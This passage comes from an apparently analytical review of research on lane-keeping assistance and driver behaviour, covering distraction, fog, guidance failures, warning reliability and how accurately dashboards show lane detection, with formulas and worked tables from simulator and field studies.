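Here $\sigma_p$ is the random error in the car's movement and $\sigma_t$ is the error in the driver's sense of how much time has passed. If the driver starts out almost certain, the uncertainty $s$ grows with the square root of time. A driver who looks up when $s$ reaches some limit would then look away for a time proportional to the square of that limit, so accepting about 10% more uncertainty would let the driver look away for about 20% longer.

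In the full model, the driver learns over many simulated drives how much future penalty to expect at each level of uncertainty, and looks up when that penalty outweighs the progress on the screen, rather than at a fixed limit. With lane centring on, uncertainty matters less because the car is likely to stay in its lane anyway, so the simulated driver looks away for longer and finishes the task sooner. Jokinen and colleagues treat this greater tolerance of uncertainty as a model of trust.

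The model was tuned on data from people driving a simulator at 60 or 120 km/h. It accounted for 89% of the variation in average glance length across eight conditions, but only 53% of the variation in lane position. Without retuning, it also captured how glances changed with lane centring at different speeds in 27,676 touchscreen interactions from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars.

The simulated driver loses points for leaving the road or driving at the wrong speed, but not for hitting another vehicle. Under this scoring, longer glances make sense, and at the lower speed the model predicted slightly better results if the driver left the lane centring alone. The match between the model's glances and real ones doesn't prove that people think this way. It would be worrying if they did, since a real driver looking at a screen can also miss a car that has stopped ahead.

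### Drivers choose the easy stretches

Most comparisons of driving with automation on and off are weakened because the driver decides when to switch it on. People tend to do so in light traffic on good roads, where they might have picked up the phone anyway. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* took account of speed and bends, but these are only part of what makes a stretch of road easy to drive. The comparison around Autopilot disengagements is more vulnerable to this problem, since a driver may switch the system off because the road ahead needs attention.

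Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, avoided this problem by instructing participants to drive manually on one randomly chosen day each week. Thirty people who had never used partial automation commuted for six to eight weeks in one of five car models. On most days they could use the automation on the motorway as they pleased, and they used it more than 70% of the time. Researchers coded 297 hours of video, at first with tape over the part of the screen that would have shown them whether the automation was on.

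On days when drivers could choose whether to use the automation, they did more side tasks with it on than with it off. But they did not do significantly more with it on than on days when they had to drive manually. If anything, this second comparison was biased towards finding a difference, because drivers chose easier stretches for the automation, while the manual days included both easy and hard ones. At least some of the apparent effect of automation on distraction therefore seems to come from where people use it.

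This doesn't settle the question, partly because thirty drivers may be too few to reveal a moderate increase. Cooper and colleagues also counted activities such as texting and radio listening without measuring how long each glance lasted, so drivers could have sent the same number of texts but looked away from the road for longer. Radio listening was more common with automation than in either kind of manual driving, but it is fairly harmless. The car's warnings for taking hands off the wheel or eyes off the road became more frequent over the weeks among drivers who received them.

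The evidence for longer glances is therefore stronger than the evidence for more side tasks. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* found that 19 drivers browsed their phones more with automation on than with it available but switched off. Studies that make this comparison cannot separate the effect of the system from the effect of the road.

### When the extra distraction outweighs the help

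Assistance can protect drivers from a distraction imposed by researchers and still lead them to accept more distraction when they are free to choose. The experiment by Roozendaal and colleagues held distraction roughly constant, so it measured how dangerous a distracted minute is with and without assistance. Lane-departure risk over a whole trip also depends on how many minutes the driver is distracted.

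The invented example below covers a one-hour trip. Assistance halves the risk in every minute, whether or not the driver is distracted, but the driver spends three times as long distracted with it.

| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted minutes | 5 | 15 |
| Departures per distracted minute | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Expected departures while distracted | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| Attentive minutes | 55 | 45 |
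| Departures per attentive minute | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Expected departures while attentive | 0.055 | 0.023 |
| Total | 0.155 | 0.173 |

The trip is about 11% riskier even though each minute is safer. If the driver had only doubled the distracted time, total risk would have fallen to 0.125. With these numbers, the assistance leaves total risk unchanged when distracted time is about 2.6 times what it was without it.

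For departures while distracted, the break-even rule has the same form as the one for drowsiness. Assistance helps if

$$k\,q<1$$

where $k$ is the factor by which distracted time grows and $q$ is the share of the original risk per distracted minute that remains. In the truck experiment, $q$ was about a third, so drivers could have spent nearly three times as long on the puzzle before leaving the lane as often as they did without help. By the end of the four-week field trial, the three groups were spending 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6 times as much of their time on side tasks with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. If those cars had protected distracted drivers as well as the truck did, all three groups would have come out ahead, the last of them only just.

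That estimate combines two very different experiments, and $q$ probably changes with the driver's behaviour. Drivers who choose when to be distracted tend to pick straight roads and light traffic, so each minute of distraction may be less dangerous than if it were imposed on them. But longer glances would make each distracted minute more dangerous, especially where the assistance is weak. Lane-keeping assistance that acts only near the line may stop a drift during a two-second glance, but it leaves the driver little time to respond if the first push is not enough.

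Better assistance lowers $q$, which allows more distraction before the benefit disappears. It also gives drivers fewer reasons to look up, so $k$ may rise. No experiment has measured both in the same drivers over months of ordinary use.

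## Reliance in fog and other poor visibility

Fog hides much of the road even from an attentive driver, whereas a distracted driver can see it again by looking up. Relying on steering assistance therefore makes more sense in fog than at most other times, provided the system can still detect the lane. In the main simulator experiments it always could, because the software supplied the lane's true position. On a real road, the car's camera has to detect the lane through the fog.

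### The far view goes first

Fog scatters light, which washes out the contrast between a white line and the tarmac. The loss grows with distance:

$$C(x)=C_0\,e^{-3x/V}$$

Here $C_0$ is the contrast without fog, $x$ is the distance to the line, and $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. The table applies the formula to a car at 100 km/h, using the near and far points that Wang and colleagues placed 0.3 and 1.0 seconds ahead of the driver, or 8 m and 28 m at this speed.

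| Visibility | Contrast left at the near point | Contrast left at the far point |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 88% | 66% |
| 100 m | 78% | 43% |
| 50 m | 61% | 19% |
| 30 m | 43% | 6% |

Drivers can lose much of the far view before their steering suffers. *Driving with a Haptic Guidance System in Degraded Visibility Conditions* (Zhao, Chevrel and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Frissen and Mars, who covered parts of the road scene with a mask of adjustable opacity. Steering did not deteriorate until the mask had removed 60% of the far view, and it became less stable from 80%. On the rough assumption that the mask is comparable to fog, those figures correspond to visibilities of about 100 m and 50 m in the table.

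Without the far point, a driver cannot anticipate bends and has to correct errors after they appear. *Modeling driver steering behavior in restricted-preview boundary-avoidance tasks* (van der El, Pool and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how this impairs steering in very thick fog. Eight people drove a winding simulated road at a fixed 50 km/h while artificial gusts disturbed the car. On some drives, fog hid everything more than 7 m ahead, the distance the car covered in half a second.

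In the fog, steering activity rose by 50% to 75% and the car's sideways acceleration by 50% to 100%. The drivers almost never held the wheel still, but the car strayed further from the middle of the lane than it did in clear air, and its centre occasionally crossed the line.

Where the road changed direction back and forth within about 35 m, this extra steering left drivers in fog further from the centreline than if they had ignored those changes. By the time they had seen the road turn and moved the wheel, the road was already turning back.

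Drivers in clear air also used the width of the lane, letting the car wander a little and smoothing out the bends. When van der El and colleagues showed drivers the lane's edges instead of a centreline to follow, steering activity fell by about 20% in clear air but rose by about 10% in fog, so a wide lane made driving easier only when drivers could see where it went.

### Why drivers sometimes weave less in fog

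Thinner fog can have the opposite effect on lane-keeping. In *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?*, Saffarian, Happee and de Winter (2012) had 27 people follow another car along a straight simulated motorway in fog that hid everything beyond 40 m. The table gives results from the part of the drive in which the car ahead held 80 km/h and participants worked the pedals themselves.

| | Clear air | Fog |
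|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | 59 m | 26 m |
| Steering activity (degrees per second) | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| SDLP | 0.30 m | 0.26 m |
| Feeling of risk (0–100%) | 11% | 32% |

Drivers in fog felt more at risk, steered more and weaved less. Saffarian and colleagues conclude that the additional steering improved lane-keeping.

In an experiment by Brooks and colleagues (2011), which both Saffarian and van der El describe, the share of time that the car spent entirely inside its lane fell only when visibility dropped below 30 m. At the experiment's speed of about 89 km/h, a car travels 30 m in 1.2 seconds. Converting visibility in the other fogs to seconds as well lets us order the three experiments by how far ahead drivers could see.

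| | Speed | Visible road | In seconds | Lane-keeping compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saffarian and colleagues | 80 km/h | 40 m | 1.8 | Better |
| Brooks and colleagues | 89 km/h | 30 m | 1.2 | Similar, but worse in thicker fog |
| van der El and colleagues | 50 km/h | 7 m | 0.5 | Worse |

This is no more than a plausible pattern, since the roads were very different. Saffarian's motorway was straight with 5 m lanes, while van der El's road curved continuously. But the change occurs roughly where the two-point model predicts. Drivers who can see more than about one second ahead still have a far point and can compensate for the haze by steering more, while those who see less can only make late corrections.

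### Keeping the lane without being able to stop

According to van der El and colleagues, Brooks and colleagues also found that drivers did not slow down significantly until visibility was drastically reduced. At 89 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 68 m to stop. A driver who can see only 30 m would have to drive at no more than about 53 km/h to stop within that distance. A driver at 89 km/h can therefore keep the lane comfortably in fog too thick to see a stationary lorry in time to stop, and will feel nothing in the steering that warns of this.

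One of Saffarian's participants slowed to about 40 km/h so as to be able to stop for an obstacle. This driver ended up 4.5 km behind the car everyone had been told to follow, and the researchers had to discard the drive. At 80 km/h, the other participants would have needed 57 m to stop but could see only 40 m.

Steering assistance could make this worse because it eases steering, the one task whose difficulty still alerts drivers that they cannot see enough. In the experiment by Melman and colleagues, continuous guidance led people to drive faster in clear air. It is unclear whether it would also do so in fog, because several of the guidance experiments fixed the speed. Zhao and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with drivers choosing their own speed.

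### Relying on the car ahead

Drivers in fog already rely on cues outside the car to follow the road. In two of Saffarian's four sessions, a controller similar to adaptive cruise control set the distance to the car ahead, and participants only steered. This allowed a comparison of the same distances in clear air and in fog, where the car ahead disappeared from view at about 35 m.

| Distance to the car ahead | Steering activity, clear | Steering activity, fog | Feeling of risk, clear | Feeling of risk, fog |
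|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 0.80 | 0.82 | 69% | 72% |
| 26 m | 0.57 | 0.76 | 20% | 28% |
| 81 m | 0.52 | 1.09 | 8% | 38% |
| 161 m | 0.79 | 1.49 | 5% | 38% |

In clear air, drivers felt safer the further back they were, but in fog they felt safest when the car ahead was just visible. When they lost sight of it, they felt more at risk and steered much more. Saffarian and colleagues conclude that the car ahead serves as a guide for steering, which helps explain why drivers follow so closely in fog. They also cite a survey of 1,773 drivers in which 65% said seeing the tail lights ahead was usually reassuring.

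The drawback is the short gap, 26 m at 80 km/h, or 1.2 seconds. The simulated car ahead always drove exactly down the middle of its lane, so participants never had to follow one that drifted.

In a later phase of the same experiment, the car ahead kept changing speed, and either the participant or a controller worked the pedals. In fog, the average gap was 29 m with the participant on the pedals and 30 m with the controller, so the view was much the same. Participants who only had to steer had more attention to spare for the lane, but they made fewer steering movements (0.86 degrees per second, compared with 1.15) and weaved more (an SDLP of 0.34 m, compared with 0.27 m).

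The paper does not explain this. Perhaps drivers relaxed once the controller was managing the risk they feared most, hitting the car ahead. If so, adaptive cruise control may lead drivers to steer less carefully in fog, which is a reason to pair it with good lane support.

### Guidance in place of a missing view

If a car ahead can give drivers some of the information that poor visibility hides, torque on the steering wheel might too. De Nijs (2011), in *The Power of Haptic Guidance*, tested this by blacking out parts of a simulator screen. The analysis covers twelve people who drove at a fixed 72 km/h on a 4 m wide road with bends of 150 to 300 m radius. On some drives they could see only the nearest 7 m of road (0.34 seconds ahead), and on others only the road beyond about 31 m (1.53 seconds ahead). The guidance steered toward the lane centre, based on the car's predicted position 0.7 seconds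 ahead.

The table gives the drivers' own workload ratings on a scale up to 20. The last two columns compare the shortest times to line crossing with those of unassisted drivers who had the full view.

| Visible road | Workload, no guidance | Workload, guidance | Time to line crossing, no guidance | Time to line crossing, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.8 | 4.0 | (baseline) | Longer |
| Far part only | 7.7 | 5.9 | Shorter | Longer |
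| Near part only | 12.3 | 9.4 | Shorter | Still shorter |

Guidance fully made up for the loss of the near view but only partly for the loss of the far view. *The value of haptic feedback in lane keeping* (de Nijs, Mulder and Abbink, 2014), a later paper on this work, also concludes that guidance is most effective in replacing the near view. This is disappointing for driving in fog, which hides the far view but leaves the near view visible.

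De Nijs had expected the opposite, because the guidance looked ahead. But it looked only 0.7 seconds ahead, which is 14 m at that speed and less than half the distance to the part of the road that drivers with only the far view could see. The guidance could respond to a bend a little before the driver did, but probably too late to replace a proper view of it.

The guidance helped drivers with only the near view start turning slightly sooner and overshoot less. *The effect of haptic guidance on driver steering performance during curve negotiation* reports another simulator experiment with twelve people, in which drivers who could see only the near road also began to turn earlier when the guidance was strong. It also reports that strong guidance decreased the average time to lane crossing when the view was limited. This result is hard to interpret because a shorter time would normally mean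 a smaller safety margin, yet the paper concludes that steering improved.

De Nijs also tested the guidance without a driver and with a driver whose screen was black. In both cases, the shortest times to line crossing were longer than those of drivers who had guidance and could see the near road. A driver with a black screen can only follow the wheel, while one who sees 7 m of road keeps making late corrections. In van der El's fog, such corrections could be worse than making none. By this measure, the drivers with a near view would have done better to rely more on the guidance.

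That conclusion holds only because the guidance was correct. The drivers did not know it was, and none had used such a system before.

There is some evidence that drivers yielded more to the motor when they saw less. With the full view, guidance made the force they applied to the wheel vary more, because they sometimes disagreed with the motor. With only the near view, guidance made the force vary less. De Nijs takes this as a sign that drivers who see too little are more willing to yield. However, guidance also made their steering smoother, which requires less variation in force whether the driver or the motor is steering.

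In the thesis, De Nijs treated all 216 bends as independent observations, although they came from only twelve people, each with a personal style of taking bends. This makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. The large effects would probably remain in a stricter analysis, but small differences might not.

### Does the same guidance help more in fog?

Mars, Deroo and Hoc (2014), in *Analysis of Human-Machine Cooperation When Driving*, compared five settings of steering guidance with no guidance. They made the road harder to see either with fog or by letting drivers control when the view was blocked. They judged how well driver and system worked together by steering reversals, steering effort and average lane position. Guidance with relatively low authority worked best overall. Raising the authority further did not improve steering, reduce how much drivers needed to look or make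 the system feel better, although more intervention may be preferable in poor visibility. According to Zhao and colleagues, drivers in this study relied more on the system in fog.

Zhao, Mars and colleagues then found no such difference in their own experiment. Fifteen people who had never used haptic guidance drove at a fixed 64 km/h on a simulated two-lane road with eleven bends, whose radii ranged from 200 m down to 50 m. Each person made four ten-minute drives, one for each combination of fog or no fog and guidance or no guidance.

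One part of the guidance used the curvature of the road ahead to calculate the torque needed for the coming bend, and the other corrected errors in the car's position. Zhao and colleagues set both to 50% of full strength, which a driver could feel clearly but which was too weak to keep the car in its lane through a bend if the driver did nothing.

| | Effect of fog | Effect of guidance | Did guidance have a different effect in fog? |
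|---|---|---|---|
| Steering reversals per minute | More | Fewer | No (p = 0.12) |
| SDLP | Lower | Lower | No (p = 0.98) |
| Driver's steering torque | No significant change | About half | No (p = 0.088) |
| Cutting of bends | No significant change | Less | No (p = 0.49) |

Fog and guidance each made the car weave less, and their effects were additive. Drivers made more small steering corrections in fog but fewer with guidance, which also made the steering smoother. A low SDLP could therefore reflect either an anxious driver working hard or a relaxed one with help. The two-point steering model that Zhao and colleagues fitted to the steering angles could not be used to separate these cases either, because it treats the driver and the motor as one system.

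They suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Mars and colleagues, one being that the two guidance systems used different control strategies. That may be part of the explanation, but it's not obvious why it would remove the extra benefit in fog. A system with data on the curvature of the road ahead supplies the information that fog hides, so one would expect it to help more in fog than in clear air.

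The other suggestion, that their road was harder, with tighter and more varied bends, is more convincing. At 64 km/h, a 50 m bend requires a sideways acceleration of more than 6 m/s², close to what ordinary tyres can manage in the wet. Drivers on such a road would find assistance very useful even in clear conditions, which leaves less room for an additional benefit in fog.

The density of the fog probably matters as well. Zhao and colleagues adjusted it until anticipating the bends was difficult but still possible, and their drivers took nearly the same path with fog as without it. The guidance therefore had little fog-related error to correct. It might help in fog as thick as van der El's, even though it showed no benefit here.

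Mars and colleagues also varied the strength of the guidance, so they could see whether the best setting shifted in fog. Zhao and colleagues tested only one strength, so they could not have detected, for example, that 50% suited drivers in clear air but 70% would have been better in fog.

The torque result does not show how much drivers relied on the system in fog. As in the earlier worked example, drivers who rely on the guidance strongly and those who rely on it weakly supply the same torque on the same path until the guidance changes. Testing whether fog increases reliance would require weakening or misdirecting the guidance during the drive and comparing how quickly drivers respond in fog and in clear air, which Zhao and colleagues did not do.

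Drivers probably rely more on steering assistance in fog, but this is not yet well demonstrated. If people weight sight and touch by their reliability, they should depend more on touch when they can't see well. The account of Mars and colleagues and de Nijs's measurements of steering force also suggest greater reliance. One experiment found no extra benefit from assistance in mild fog, but that is only weak evidence against it.

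### When the camera is in the fog too

All of this evidence is limited to cases where the driver's information gets worse and the system's does not. De Nijs's black mask covered the driver's view but did not affect the guidance, and Zhao's guidance received the road's curvature from the simulation, however thick the fog on the screen.

On a real road, the driver and the camera may even make the same mistake. After rain, for example, both could take a shiny tar seam for the lane line. The earlier formula assumed independent errors. With a correlation $\rho$ between them, it becomes:

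$$\sigma^2=w_h^2\sigma_h^2+(1-w_h)^2\sigma_v^2+2w_h(1-w_h)\,\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_v$$

As before, $\sigma_v$ is the driver's own error, $\sigma_h$ is the guidance's error, and $w_h$ is the weight the driver gives the guidance. The numbers in the table are invented. They assume that the driver's own error in fog is 0.3 m throughout and that the driver always chooses the best possible weight.

| | Guidance error | Correlation | Combined error |
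|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator: fog affects only the driver | 0.2 m | 0 | 0.17 m |
| Road: fog affects both, errors unrelated | 0.3 m | 0 | 0.21 m |
| Road: errors partly shared | 0.3 m | 0.5 | 0.26 m |
| Road: errors mostly shared | 0.3 m | 0.9 | 0.29 m |

Guidance removes almost half of the driver's error in the simulator but hardly any in the last row. The driver would have trouble noticing the difference, because a wheel that pulls toward where they are already looking feels like confirmation.

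Fog may be one of the easier kinds of poor visibility for a camera. Guidance like de Nijs's needs the car's position and heading, which a camera can estimate from the nearest stretch of road. In fog with 50 m visibility, lane lines 14 m ahead keep 43% of their contrast. Guidance like Zhao's also needs the road's curvature further ahead. At 72 km/h, the road two seconds ahead is 40 m away, where only 9% of the contrast is left.

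In poor visibility, a car's camera is most likely to lose the same information that the driver is missing. A stored map could supply the shape of a bend, but the car would still have to work out its position in the lane.

Heavy rain, spray and low sun differ from fog because they can hide the lines right in front of the car. A driver can often still steer by a kerb, a barrier or the car ahead, but a system that depends on lane lines cannot, so its error may grow faster than the driver's. In such conditions the best weight on the guidance may fall as the view gets worse, whereas in the simulators it rises. At night, headlights light only the near road, so the driver loses the far view much as in fog, although reflective lines may remain quite clear to a camera. Experiments with simulated fog are a poor guide to any of these conditions, and measurements have to come from real cameras in each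 condition.

Wang's thesis concludes that the right strength of guidance depends heavily on how reliable the driver's view is, and that designing for this would make drivers more willing to accept the guidance. Mars and colleagues suggest that more intervention may suit poor visibility. Together, these appear to support giving the system more authority in fog. That would be right if the system can still detect the lane, but otherwise it would push harder in the wrong direction when the driver is least able to tell.

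A safer rule would tie steering authority to how well the system can currently find the lane rather than to how bad the weather is. But support would then fade just when the driver most wanted it. The driver would also need to know that it had faded, which depends on the car recognising the problem and reporting it. Yang and colleagues' study of dashboard lane status examined how far drivers can rely on the car to do this.

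## When the assistance stops, errs or gives no warning

Lane support can cut out, steer towards the wrong place, fail to give a warning, or lose the lane while the dashboard still shows it as detected. These failures differ mainly in how easily a driver can notice them. A driver holding the wheel feels the steering torque stop, but gets no cue when a warning fails to sound.

### When the torque disappears

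Wang and colleagues' simulated drivers ran wide when guidance cut out in a bend. In one simulator experiment, 32 people aged 23 to 38 faced the same failure. They drove at a fixed 100 km/h on a 3.6 m wide road and clicked a button on the steering wheel whenever a red square appeared on the screen. Each person drove once without guidance and once with each of four kinds, all based on the car's predicted position one second ahead. Two were continuous, and the strong version had twice the torque of the other. The other two were bandwidth guidance, which started when the predicted position was more than 0.5 m from the centre. The simpler one stopped as soon as the predicted position was back within 0.5 m, while "bandwidth with return" kept pulling until it was within 0.1 m.

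The researchers warned all participants that the support might shut down. They switched it off 41 m before a right-hand bend and compared that bend with an identical one earlier in the drive.

| | No guidance | Bandwidth | Bandwidth with return | Continuous | Strong continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lateral error before the shutdown (m) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| SDLP before the shutdown (m) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
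| Largest error in the earlier bend, guidance on (m) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Largest error in the later bend, guidance off (m) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Shortest time to line crossing, guidance off (s) | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

All four kinds of guidance prevented the largest errors about equally well. Continuous guidance also kept the car closer to the centre the rest of the time, but it left an aftereffect, which was worst with the strong version. After the strong version shut down, a driver one standard deviation worse than average strayed 0.95 m, enough to put a 1.8 m car over the line. The bandwidth versions left no detectable aftereffect, because drivers had been steering for themselves nearly all the time.

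The aftereffect was brief, and the researchers argue that it is less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance, because the shortest time to line crossing was 3.7 seconds after the strong version shut down and 2.4 seconds in unassisted driving. But the unassisted figure covers six and a half minutes and the other only 14 seconds, and a longer drive has more chances to produce a bad moment. In the same bend, the shortest time in unassisted driving averaged 5.2 seconds, so the shutdown did make that stretch of road more dangerous.

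Drivers made different errors when the assistance stopped. With continuous guidance, those who had pushed harder against the wheel just before the shutdown tended to end up further right, towards the inside of the bend (a correlation of about 0.55). Perhaps they were already trying to cut the bend while the motor held them back. Drivers can therefore make steering errors when the motor stops, whether they had been yielding to it or resisting it.

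*Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior* (Romano, Maggi and colleagues, 2020) describes a related experiment by Miller and colleagues, in which drivers weaved more after a system strong enough to steer by itself stopped assisting.

 

In *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) had used research on how people learn movements to predict aftereffects. In one experiment they cite, a robot arm pushed people's hands sideways as they reached for a target. With practice they learned to reach straight, and when the push suddenly stopped, their hands curved the opposite way. In another, people moved a lever to a target they could not see. One group practised with a physical block that stopped them at the target in 83% of trials. Without the block, they did worse than a group for whom it had been gradually withdrawn, especially the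 next day.

From this, de Winter and Dodou conclude that systems should help only when a driver strays beyond acceptable limits. They also suggest that drivers could lose skill over long periods of continuous guidance. The aftereffect has since appeared in the simulator, but the skill loss remains a hypothesis. The lever experiment tested people learning a new movement, whereas experienced drivers already know how to steer.

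Abbink and colleagues argue the opposite, that drivers should interact continuously with the automation and keep final authority over it. The 32-driver experiment also gives this view some support. Most drivers noticed when continuous guidance stopped, but most did not notice when bandwidth guidance stopped, because they had needed it so rarely. With the simpler bandwidth version, the car was beyond the 0.5 m threshold only 2.8% of the time. Failing to notice does little harm if the driver stays attentive, but it is much more dangerous if the driver then picks up a phone and relies on the guidance to correct the steering. A test in the very next bend cannot detect this danger.

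Researchers on both sides debated whether the driver and the system should steer together (shared control) or take turns (traded control) in de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. They agreed that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones.

### When the guidance is wrong

Guidance that works as designed can still steer the car into an obstacle. If a box lies in the middle of the lane, a system that detects only the lane lines will keep pulling the car towards it. De Winter and Dodou expect that steering around the box against the force of the motor takes more effort and time than steering around it unassisted. In Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment, drivers with an interrupted view hit more than three times as many obstacles with guidance as without it.

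De Winter and Dodou also expect over-reliance to be worse with haptic guidance than with automatic steering. They reason that drivers clearly have to monitor automatic steering, whereas they are tempted to give way to haptic guidance. Studies of production cars make this doubtful, because drivers using partial automation also had a clear duty to monitor, yet many looked away for longer or took their hands off the wheel.

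A subtler error occurs when the system's estimate of the lane centre is slightly off. Lane cameras usually sit on the windscreen, so replacing the glass means remounting the camera. IIHS tests found that a camera pointing 0.6 degrees too far right could shift the system's aim by up to about 0.7 m. Romano and colleagues studied how drivers respond to a system with this kind of error.

Sixteen people drove a moving simulator at the University of Leeds on a winding rural road and a motorway. The guidance was continuous but too weak to steer the car by itself. Over successive 15-minute drives, the researchers shifted the guidance target 0.33 m to the left on the rural road, and 0.66 m to the right and to the left on both roads.

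The 0.66 m errors moved the car's average position by only 0.07 to 0.10 m because drivers corrected most of the error. But on the motorway they made more steering reversals, and the share of time spent less than 3.5 seconds from the line rose by four to six percentage points. The errors therefore made driving less safe, yet drivers' ratings of workload and of comfort and trust did not change measurably.

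The errors always came in the same order, so their effects are hard to separate from those of practice or tiredness. Lane position, time to line crossing and steering activity in bends all improved between the error-free drives at the beginning and end, so practice cannot explain why time to line crossing and steering activity got worse with the errors. The result for the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) is less clear, because SDLP also rose between the two error-free drives.

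By the earlier weighting formula, these drivers gave the guidance a weight of about 0.10 to 0.15. They were alert, could see the road well and had been told to stay near the centre. The hypothetical driver in bad light gave it a weight of 0.69, so the same 0.66 m error would move the car by 0.46 m. That is over half of the 0.85 m between a centred 1.8 m car and the line in a 3.5 m lane. Hands-off lane centring would move the car by the full 0.66 m, leaving 0.19 m.

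### When a warning does not sound

Warnings fail by sounding needlessly or by not sounding at all. *Influence of lane departure warnings onset and reliability on car drivers' behaviors* (Navarro, Deniel and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulator test of missed warnings with 36 people. While the drivers read words aloud from a screen low on the dashboard, without looking up, the simulator sometimes turned the car by one degree, which at 90 km/h moves it sideways at 0.44 m/s. The warning, a rumble-strip sound, worked every time for one group of 12 drivers, 83% of the time for a second group of 12 and 66% of the time for a third.

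Drivers with working warnings spent 4.45 seconds out of the lane, compared with 5.64 seconds for drivers without a system, and started steering 0.3 seconds sooner. When a warning failed for the first time, they did about as badly as drivers without a system. They benefited fully again from the next working warning. The warnings' reliability had no significant effect on drivers' trust.

Edwards, Cooper and Ton (2015), in *Human Factors of Vehicle-Based Lane Departure Warning Systems*, warned drivers with a vibrating seat that worked 100%, 90% or 70% of the time. Sixty people drove simulated rural roads in Minnesota while gusts pushed the car out of its lane, and they could do a touchscreen task at their own pace. Half drove without warnings first, and the other half did so last.

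In the group that began without warnings, time out of the lane fell from 2.80 seconds to between 2.1 and 2.5 seconds once the warnings were on, but by then these drivers had also had 48 minutes of practice with gusts. The two groups' first drives, one with warnings and one without, give a fairer comparison. Time out of the lane did not differ significantly between those drives, although drivers with warnings did not go as far out (about 2.3 m, compared with 2.6 m).

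The group that lost the warnings at the end did no worse without them. Edwards and colleagues therefore found no sign of over-reliance, but note that about an hour and a half of exposure may have been too short to produce it. Drivers whose warnings worked 70% of the time rated the system less reliable and less dependable than those whose warnings always worked, but recovered from departures just as well.

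In both experiments a missed warning appeared fairly harmless, but both probably understate the danger. In the French experiment, the reading task ended when the car left the lane, so the blank screen prompted drivers to look up even when no warning sounded. In Minnesota, each gust came with the noise of wind. A driver reading a message on a real road gets no such cue. The French drivers also could not choose how long to look away, so the experiment could not show whether relying on the warning made them look away for longer.

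Navarro and colleagues suggest designing systems to give fewer false alarms, even if they miss more lane departures, because false alarms lead people to switch warnings off. That makes sense for drivers who watch the road and treat the warning as a backup, but missed departures are more dangerous for a driver who assumes it is safe to keep reading until a warning sounds.

### When the dashboard still shows a lane

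Many cars display whether the system can currently detect the lane lines, typically by changing the colour of a small picture of the lane. In principle, this lets drivers rely on the system only when it works. Yang and colleagues tested how reliable the display is, using 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of real driving in 13 models: eight from Toyota and Lexus, four from Hyundai and one from Honda. The recordings came from a collection of drives in which lane-keeping was difficult.

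Nobody outside the manufacturers can observe what a car's own camera detects, and no record exists of whether the lines were really detectable in each second. The researchers therefore combined three imperfect yes-or-no signals:

- **The display.** Did it show the lane as not detected?
- **Another camera.** Was the lane-line confidence of a separate device on the windscreen, running independent software, below 0.5?
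- **The driver.** Within the next three seconds, did the driver's steering torque rise above the level that it exceeded only 5% of the time in that vehicle?

Their method, latent-class analysis, comes from medicine, where doctors may have several fallible tests for a disease and no definitive one. It assumes that the lane lines are either degraded or not in each second, and that the signals make their errors independently. Let $\pi$ be the share of degraded seconds. Each signal $k$ has a sensitivity $Se_k$, the chance that it says yes in a degraded second, and a specificity $Sp_k$, the chance that it says no in any other second. With the signals numbered 1 to 3 in the order above, the probability that only the other camera gives a yes is:

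$$P=\pi\,(1-Se_1)\,Se_2\,(1-Se_3)+(1-\pi)\,Sp_1\,(1-Sp_2)\,Sp_3$$

Three yes-or-no signals can produce eight patterns of answers, each with its own formula. Because the shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, the recordings provide seven independent numbers, exactly enough to solve for the seven unknowns. By this calculation, 13% of the seconds were degraded.

| | Display | Other camera | Driver's steering |
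|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 47% | 80% | 29% |
| Specificity | 84% | 99% | 94% |

The formula above covers seconds in which the display shows the lane as detected, the other camera has low confidence and the driver makes no hard steering input. Seconds with degraded lines that fit this pattern make up 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71 = 3.9% of all driving time, and those without degraded lines make up 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.7%. The total is 4.6%, close to the 4.4% or so in the recordings. The lines were therefore degraded in about 85% of the seconds that fit the pattern.

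The display missed more than half of the degraded seconds, and the makes differed widely:

| | All | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds shown as "not detected" | 47% | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Low-confidence episodes in which the display never changed | 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Silent seconds per hour of driving | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |
| "Not detected" readings that fell in degraded seconds | 30% | 24% | 40% | 67% |

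An episode is a period of at least two seconds in which the other camera's confidence stayed low. A silent second is one in which that confidence was low but the display still showed the lane as detected. When the display changed during an episode, it usually changed immediately. A driver who sees no change at first will therefore usually not see one by waiting a few more seconds.

When the display read "detected", it was right 92% of the time. But the lines were fine in 87% of all seconds, so a driver who ignored the display and always assumed the lines were fine would have been right almost as often. The model of car predicted the display's readings better than the road did. Toyotas showed the lane as lost less often on faded markings (21% of seconds) than on clear ones (31%).

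Honda's result suggests that better displays are possible, but it comes from one model and about 75 minutes of driving. The makes were also driven on different roads, so the table is not a fair ranking.

### What follows a silent second

The driver was steering in 78% of the silent seconds, usually through a sharp turn at low speed. The remaining 22%, or 48 seconds per hour of driving, are more worrying because the driver's torque over the next three seconds was below the vehicle's usual level, which suggests that the system was steering.

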